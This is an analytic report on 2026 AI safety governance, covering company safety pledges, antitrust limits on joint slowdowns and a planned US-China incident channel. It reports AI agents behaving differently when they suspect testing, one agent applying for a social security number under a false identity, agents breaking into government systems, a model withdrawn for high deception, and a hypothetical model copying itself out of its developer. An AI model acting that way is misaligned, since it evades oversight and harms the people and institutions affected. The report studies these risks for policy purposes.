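Two governments that trust each other can share more than ten can. Britain and Canada first agreed in 2024 to exchange staff and share computing power for joint research. On 13 October 2026 they renewed the partnership with three priorities, which the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out:

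1. They will work on compatible AI security standards, so that each country can recognise practices approved in the other.
2. They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.
3. They will regularly compare notes on frontier models and new risks, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The second priority adds the most to the network's existing work. Details of how a model could help an attacker are too dangerous to circulate widely, and the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already have secure ways to share secrets. The third is weaker than it looks, because the two governments promised measures to make staff exchanges happen in 2024 but only promised to explore exchanges two years later.

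Britain and Australia signed a similar memorandum in May 2026, when Australia was still setting up its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia also has an agreement with Canada. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports that Britain and Germany have agreed to cooperate on research, testing and standards, and that Germany plans its own institute.

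### Consent, China and models that notice

Cooperation between institutes doesn't solve the problem of access, because they mostly depend on the same few American companies. When the US government blocked the British institute's access to American models, no other member could have supplied them. Adan and colleagues also warn that evaluators who could lose access have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Companies have promised to allow outside testing, but this helps only as long as they keep their promises.

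No Chinese body belongs to the network, although China has comparable organisations, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which helped write the World Internet Conference report of November 2026. One of the report's main proposals is that countries coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable, which is close to the network's purpose. The institutes can test Chinese open-weight models without an invitation, but they learn nothing from this about models that Chinese companies have not released. China is unlikely to join soon, because the United States is using its membership to counter authoritarian influence.

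Better testing methods may also become less useful as models learn to recognise tests. In the third exercise, testers counted at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. One agent applied for a social security number under an invented identity, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. An agent that does something harmful because it thinks nothing is real may look more dangerous than it is, while one that behaves well because it suspects a test will look safer. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, since crude ones revealed many of the simulations to the agents. But some agents seemed to notice without that clue, so realistic tools alone may not be enough.

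## What have AI companies promised governments, and have they kept their promises?

Most governments can't force a developer to hand over a model or its records, so they have asked companies for promises instead. Companies have made five main sets since 2023, besides smaller ones such as the Paris call of November 2026:

| Promises | Who made them | Main promise | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
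| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies | Test models, protect them from theft, report on them | No set penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Publish a safety framework; hold back models that are too dangerous | No set penalty |
| Hiroshima process reports (2025) | About 20 organisations in the first round | Answer public questions about safety practices | No set penalty |
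| EU code of practice (2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others; not Meta | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | Fines if the company also breaks the AI Act |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six American companies | Set up four layers of controls and audits | No set penalty |

Only the EU code is backed by a law. A company that broke one of the other promises would mainly risk its reputation. In principle, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would struggle to prove a breach where the wording is vague.

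### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had made eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to:

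- test models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly what their models can and can't do;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
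- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would keep to this until regulations on the same issues took effect. Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that nobody had said who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers marked every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, and the whole team settled the rest.

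The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The differences between commitments were even larger:

| Commitment | Average score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed automatically because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Rewarding reports of weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
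| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues also give the last figure as 22.9% in one place, but the average can't be above 20.8% if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

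A zero means that the study found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some companies, such as Palantir, mostly don't develop models, so they have few model weights to protect. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

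The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments better.

FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, only a handful of companies would comment publicly on whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection AI said it would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments formally remained.

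### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting capability thresholds and describing what the company would do if a model crossed them. Each also promised that it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below its threshold. The original signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks.

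By December 2025 only 12 of the 20 had done so, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, the three Chinese signatories;
- Inflection AI, an American company;
- Mistral AI, a French company;
- the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

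The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published narrower documents. IBM's summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Nobody appears to have published a newer count.

Counting frameworks also misses changes in what they promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, which the racing models also describe. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and nobody would react. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later revisions of Anthropic's policy.

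Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed separate safety commitments at home in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The results mostly stay private. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. The Chinese companies may therefore be doing more than outsiders can see, as may the American companies that scored zero on security.

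#### The coordination gap

Even a company that follows its framework perfectly may be unprepared for a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that frameworks focus on preventing harm and neglect what companies, governments and others should do together if prevention fails.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have frameworks that set thresholds for extra safeguards inside the company. But they treat each type of danger separately and decide mostly by themselves. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. The frameworks have no explicit plan for that case, and other organisations don't know how the developer would decide what to do. Cloud providers, hospitals and governments might first discuss such a case during the emergency.

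Mengesha blames incentives more than ignorance. The developer pays for preparations that mostly benefit others, and publishing a plan limits its freedom to react. A badly chosen trigger can also cause false alarms, which make people less willing to act next time.

Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. Countries have to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for the severity of accidents. Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans for AI, which would work in four steps:

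1. An independent panel chooses scenarios, such as a model escaping.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

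A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. But someone would have to judge whether that had happened, and companies might file cautious plans to protect their money. The paper argues for the registry but doesn't test it. Still, the break-in in Australia fits its diagnosis, because OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach the country's AI Safety Institute.

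### The Hiroshima reports and the EU code

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. Its 11 points include risk management, security and transparency. Individual companies signed the White House commitments but not this code. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use a reporting framework run by the OECD to show how they apply the code.

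Each company answers the same questions about how it finds risks, manages them and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all took part in the first round. The common format makes companies easier to compare. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers, so the reports are better evidence of companies' claims than of their practices.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is much more demanding. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; major cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, a developer has to write a framework that sorts models into risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached. The developer also has to estimate when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached,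 which gives officials time to prepare.

Signatories promise to report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. If a five-day rule had applied in Australia, counting from the date when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare intrusion, Services Australia would have heard about it by 17 August 2026 instead of on 10 September.

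A developer that refuses to sign the code, like Meta, has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission can't fine a company just for departing from the code, but the same conduct may break the Act. In October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, so there is little evidence yet of how well the signatories are complying.

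### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is closer to the 2023 commitments than to the EU code. On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA reported:

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, especially for hacking, biological and chemical threats; stop them from breaking into systems | Announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
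| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

(Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.)

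These deadlines require less than they seem to. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, includes a fuller White House statement, which says the companies will announce a "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls in December. There is no public deadline for finishing the controls. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so an auditor could start work without an agreed standard to check against.

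Much else remains undefined:

- **Key terms.** Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the signatories didn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.
- **Auditors and tests.** The signatories chose no common auditor and no single testing method, Business Standard reported, though they promised to meet regularly to develop standards.
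- **Publication.** Companies don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.
- **Supervision.** Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but the accord gives them no powers.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies criticised the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" set up the four layers, and the official says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The point about enforcement is sound, but the pact is slightly firmer than those two words suggest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and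 Industry Leaders* quotes the end of the text, where the companies say they "are committed to doing this".

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm during development. The four layers include an external auditor but no embedded experts. The idea of embedding experts appears in an essay about slowing AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published two weeks earlier.

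### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

None of the five sets of promises limits how fast companies develop AI. In July 2026, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted to make it possible to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

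The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

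On 12 September Amodei went further and called on companies to slow development of new models until safeguards could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

This support created a legal problem. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better AI models could leave customers with less to choose from. Safety concerns are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition would endanger public safety. AI companies face less legal risk when they agree on how to test a model than when they agree on how fast to build one.

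#### The lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their evidence includes the public statements of 12 September and "Pacing the Frontier".

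Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accept each company's right to slow down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, fears that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the companies determine how safe it is.

The subscribers may find it hard to prove their case. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to carry it out, and the July statement asked for government action, which competitors can lawfully request together. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work. That remark might help the subscribers, but he was talking about giving people confidence in AI safety,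 which need not involve a joint slowdown.

#### Possible legal fixes

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department can already tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan. Such a statement would reassure them about prosecution, but their customers could still sue.

A legal exemption could protect AI companies from US antitrust claims if they agreed to slow development together. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the rules get a defence against antitrust claims. Using the Act to slow AI down would stretch the law, and it would need support from the president, who has called the danger of an AI takeover a "HOAX". Congress could pass a narrower exemption for AI safety, with officials present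 at meetings and a ban on discussing prices. Neither approach would protect the companies from European competition law.

The most secure fix is for the government to set the limit itself. Companies that obey a legal limit don't need to agree on one, and the subscribers don't object to companies asking for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A legal limit is also the slowest fix, because Congress would have to act.

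A company can stop work on a model on its own without raising an antitrust problem, as OpenAI did in September with GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed high levels of deception. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing without a formal agreement by watching and responding to each other. Courts usually allow such independent reactions, but if rivals set up a system to share details of their progress, a court might treat it as evidence of an agreement.

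### Can the industry police itself?

The best argument for self-regulation is speed. Companies know their models better than officials do, and they can change a safeguard in days, while a law takes months or years. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, said the accord was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". Companies can also try out rules that governments later adopt. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the EU, California and New York had used the idea in their rules.

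Critics answer that the companies' incentives haven't changed. A pause costs the company money immediately, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Sanger points out that drug companies can't approve their own medicines and Boeing can't certify its own planes. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, said the Biden administration knew at the time that promises wouldn't be enough. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all promised in July 2023 to test for hacking abilities. In the months before they signed the accord, all three disclosed break-ins by their own models, so testing is evidently not enough to contain models.

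The two sides agree on more than they seem to, since a voluntary rule can be a useful first draft of a law and still be a poor substitute for one. Whether it works in the meantime depends partly on its design. Companies have most often kept promises that required little of them or helped their business, such as describing what a model can do. In Wang and colleagues' study, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored 74% on average, compared with about 40% for the other companies. The group's published advice on meeting commitments may have helped, but its members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and more public attention.

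Precise promises are easier to check. It's easy to see whether a company has published a safety framework, but it's unclear exactly what a company must do to "empower" a safety team. A deadline alone doesn't ensure that companies deliver on time, as the late Seoul frameworks show. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies say what evidence would prove they had kept each promise, and publish a progress report after about six months. They also recommend different promises for different kinds of company.

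The US government has sometimes made such checks impossible. In August 2026 it reviewed a voluntary framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government had no plans to publish the text. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the companies have agreed to or whether they are doing it.

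Companies have the clearest reason to keep a promise when the law requires them to. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. But the companies still write the frameworks, so a company that finds its commitments too demanding can weaken them and still comply.

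## Can the United States and China cooperate on safety while they compete?

The United States and China have the two most advanced AI industries, so each must consider how the other would respond before slowing frontier development. In the autumn of 2026, their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. In the same weeks, the US government tightened its limits on the computing power that Chinese companies can use. The cooperation has continued so far, but most of it is still only planned.

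### What the two governments have agreed

The American and Chinese accounts of their three main agreements have grown further apart:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in similar words |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents; both countries will say "super intelligence" | The same dialogue and channel, under the name "AI" |
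| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military actions; the two countries will work on rules together | More cooperation on AI, which must always remain under human control |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the Lima statement at their last meeting before Biden left office. It covers only nuclear weapons, and neither government offered a way to check compliance, but both put the statement in writing. Officials had met in Geneva that May for the two governments' first talks on AI, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. They held no second round under Biden.

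#### Washington

The September agreement began as an American proposal. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that their governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Chinese officials didn't say whether they accepted. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, though Beijing has persistently asked to reopen that issue.

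Xi visited the White House later that week, and he and President Trump approved the idea. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries will set up a channel for incidents and hold another round of dialogue "by November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's announcement, includes both points but not the new name for AI. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the wording the Americans had adopted, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

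Xi and Trump described the agreement very differently. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted "to stop our progress", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

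They also disagree about how AI should be governed beyond bilateral talks. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Six days earlier at the UN, Trump had rejected global control of AI.

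Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. This puts AI safety in the hands of trade officials, who meet often and have their leaders' attention. But they also bargain over tariffs and minerals, so either side could delay the AI talks to win concessions on those issues.

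#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

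Requiring a person to take part in every military decision would rule out some automated air defences, which have to react in seconds. Requiring a person's approval only before major operations would change little, because commanders already approve those.

VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that neither version appears in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general remark that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but officers in both countries have no written text to follow.

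Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who approves such a recommendation in a few seconds has little control over the decision.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may want rules that the two countries write themselves, but he gave no details.

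#### Did the November dialogue take place?

It isn't clear whether the promised exchange took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. The Korea Times had taken the White House's "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting, in which case their meeting in Shenzhen fulfilled the promise. But on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the talks had happened.

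### How an incident channel would work

The channel's main purpose is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power grid, as an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered such a break-in.

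Officials have settled very little of how the channel would work, at least in public:

| Question | Known by early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | The American proposal covers incidents that affect national security | What counts as an incident, and how serious it must be |
| Who receives it? | Senior officials have contacted each other directly | Which office would answer, and whether at any hour |
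| What happens next? | Nothing beyond the warning itself | Whether the receiver must reply, investigate or hold off from retaliating |

The mechanism was still not operational in mid-November, according to a Reuters report that VOA (2026) summarised. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

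A working channel would probably need steps like these:

1. A company notices that its agent has entered a foreign system and tells its own government.
2. That government decides whether the incident is serious enough to report.
3. An official sends a short message saying when it happened, which systems the agent reached, that nobody ordered it, and how to block it.
4. The other government compares the message with its own records and contains the agent.
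5. Both sides exchange findings until they agree that the incident is over.

A hotline between governments can only carry warnings that companies have given them, and that first step may be the slowest. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about its agent. The United States places no general federal safety duties on frontier developers, so the US government might learn of an incident after the Chinese government does.

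The second step needs a definition of "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in The Straits Times whether it would include a stolen model, a hack that used AI, or a market crash. A narrow definition would miss early signs of trouble, while a broad one would produce so many alerts that officials might stop paying attention. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem by choosing a few clear cases. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accident that could set off one of its nuclear weapons.

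A crisis line also works only if someone answers it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, CBS News reported. The memorandum could help, but officials would still have to decide which line to use if an AI agent broke into a military network.

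The fourth step depends on trust. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. The receiving government would therefore want evidence, such as the agent's logs, but the sender might be reluctant to share logs that reveal how its model works. Officials could agree in advance on which records to share, which would be much easier than negotiating during an emergency.

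### Chips and supply chains

On 15 November, four days before the leaders met, the US State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI. According to VOA, the signatories are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025.

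The ten countries promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks that the industry needs. They also want joint action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies", terms American officials often use about China. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it didn't mean to isolate any one country.

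A day later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Earlier export controls limited which chips companies could ship to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the best ones in data centres elsewhere. Under the new rule, companies need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few.

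The same people run both the chip controls and the safety dialogue with China. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he prepared the dialogue.

China objected to both measures. Asked about the declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form exclusive groups, according to China News Service. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rule. On 1 December it accused Washington of trying to suppress China's AI development and criticised the Treasury for sanctioning Chinese AI start-ups over alleged trade-secret theft, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

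Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport with a hug, and China called their talks "positive and constructive". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. This suggests the two governments can keep talking about safety while they fight over chips, though the talks haven't yet required either side to give anything up.

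The chip dispute will probably matter more if the talks turn to limits on frontier models. Chinese officials already think Washington wants to hold back their industry, so they might see a request to slow down as part of the same effort. Trump voiced a similar suspicion in September, when he said that China wanted to stop American progress.

### What can rivals safely share?

Cooperation on safety can help a rival as well as protect against it, depending on what the two sides share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The paper concludes that research on verification and shared protocols (agreed procedures for doing something safely) may be suitable.

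Applying similar questions to four kinds of work gives different answers:

| Kind of work | Would it leak capability? | Would it leak security secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Little, beyond a hint of what the model can do | Some: the weakness the agent used, and how someone detected it |
| Test methods | Little for general procedures, more for ways of getting a model's best performance | A lot if they include questions about weapons or results for unreleased models |
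| Verification research | Little | Little on paper, much more inside a working data centre |
| Safeguards | Often a lot | A lot if they show how to get round a filter |

Incident warnings are the easiest to share because the sender can leave out most details. One government can tell the other that an agent is in a network and how to block it without naming the model. Disclosing the weakness that let the agent in is harder. The victim needs to know about it to fix it, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret for its own use. The two governments could agree to disclose any weakness that an agent has already exploited, since others may find it too.

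In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The international network of safety institutes already publishes much of this guidance, such as advice to repeat tests and read transcripts, so sharing that part with China would reveal nothing new.

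Test questions are more sensitive. A good set of tasks on making a pathogen shows which steps are hard, and a developer that has the questions can train its model to pass. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model carry a different risk, because anyone who has them can make a model more capable. Each country could write its own questions and keep its techniques to itself, while both use a common procedure and reporting format.

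Verification research is unusually well suited to cooperation because both countries need to trust the result. If American engineers alone designed a device to monitor chips, Chinese officials would suspect a backdoor, and American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese design. Designing it together lets each side check for tricks, and the work has little commercial value to steal.

Safeguards are harder to share because work on them often makes a model more useful too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Militaries would also be interested in a method that made agents reliably obey orders.

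Nuclear weapons provide precedents for both sharing safety technology with a rival and withholding it. The United States offered the Soviet Union its technology for locks that prevent unauthorised use of the weapons. When China asked for help with similar locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design.

Some safeguards are safer to share with a rival than others. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model takes away a capability, so a government loses little by teaching a rival to do it. The United States would also benefit directly, because many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, some of which have weak safeguards.

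### Engage, or keep the lead?

Supporters of engagement can point out that leading in AI protects neither country from an accident in the other. A warning channel requires little of either side and could prevent a cyber incident from turning into a conflict. Bessent himself calls a move from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers very important (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

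Fudenberg and Koh's results on hidden progress suggest that openness could also make restraint easier if the two countries are in a trust game. Regular talks won't reveal what happens inside a laboratory, but officials who know each other and use the same words for risks are more likely to agree on measures that would.

The argument for sharing little is that the American lead itself provides safety. Bessent told CNBC that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model to defenders first is an example of how a lead can help. If a Chinese developer had reached that level first and released an open-weight model, attackers would have had it at the same time as defenders.

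Anyone who doubts China's promises has a further reason for caution, because neither side can yet check what the other does with the information it gets. If only one side kept to an agreed slowdown, the other would gain the lead. Trump made the general argument in September when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

These are good reasons not to share advanced training methods or test results for unreleased models. They hardly count against sharing incident warnings, which reveal little a rival could build on. Bessent can consistently favour both the lead and the channel, as he does. The conflict between the two cases is over pacing, because a country can't slow down for safety and also get as far ahead as possible.

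#### How large is the lead?

The answer depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Estimate of the American lead |
|---|---|
| Trump's own figure, September 2026 | At least a year, perhaps two |
| Chinese AI founders, on China's shortage of computing power | About two years |
| Open-weight models compared with the best closed ones | 3 to 12 months |
| Hacking ability, from Mythos to Zhipu's open-weight model | About five months |
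| Chips, according to Bessent | "Probably many years" |

Trump gave no source for his figure beyond "some people say two years". The estimates in the middle rows have more evidence behind them, but they compare only released models, and leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. Bessent was talking about China's ability to make its own chips, which limits future models more than current ones.

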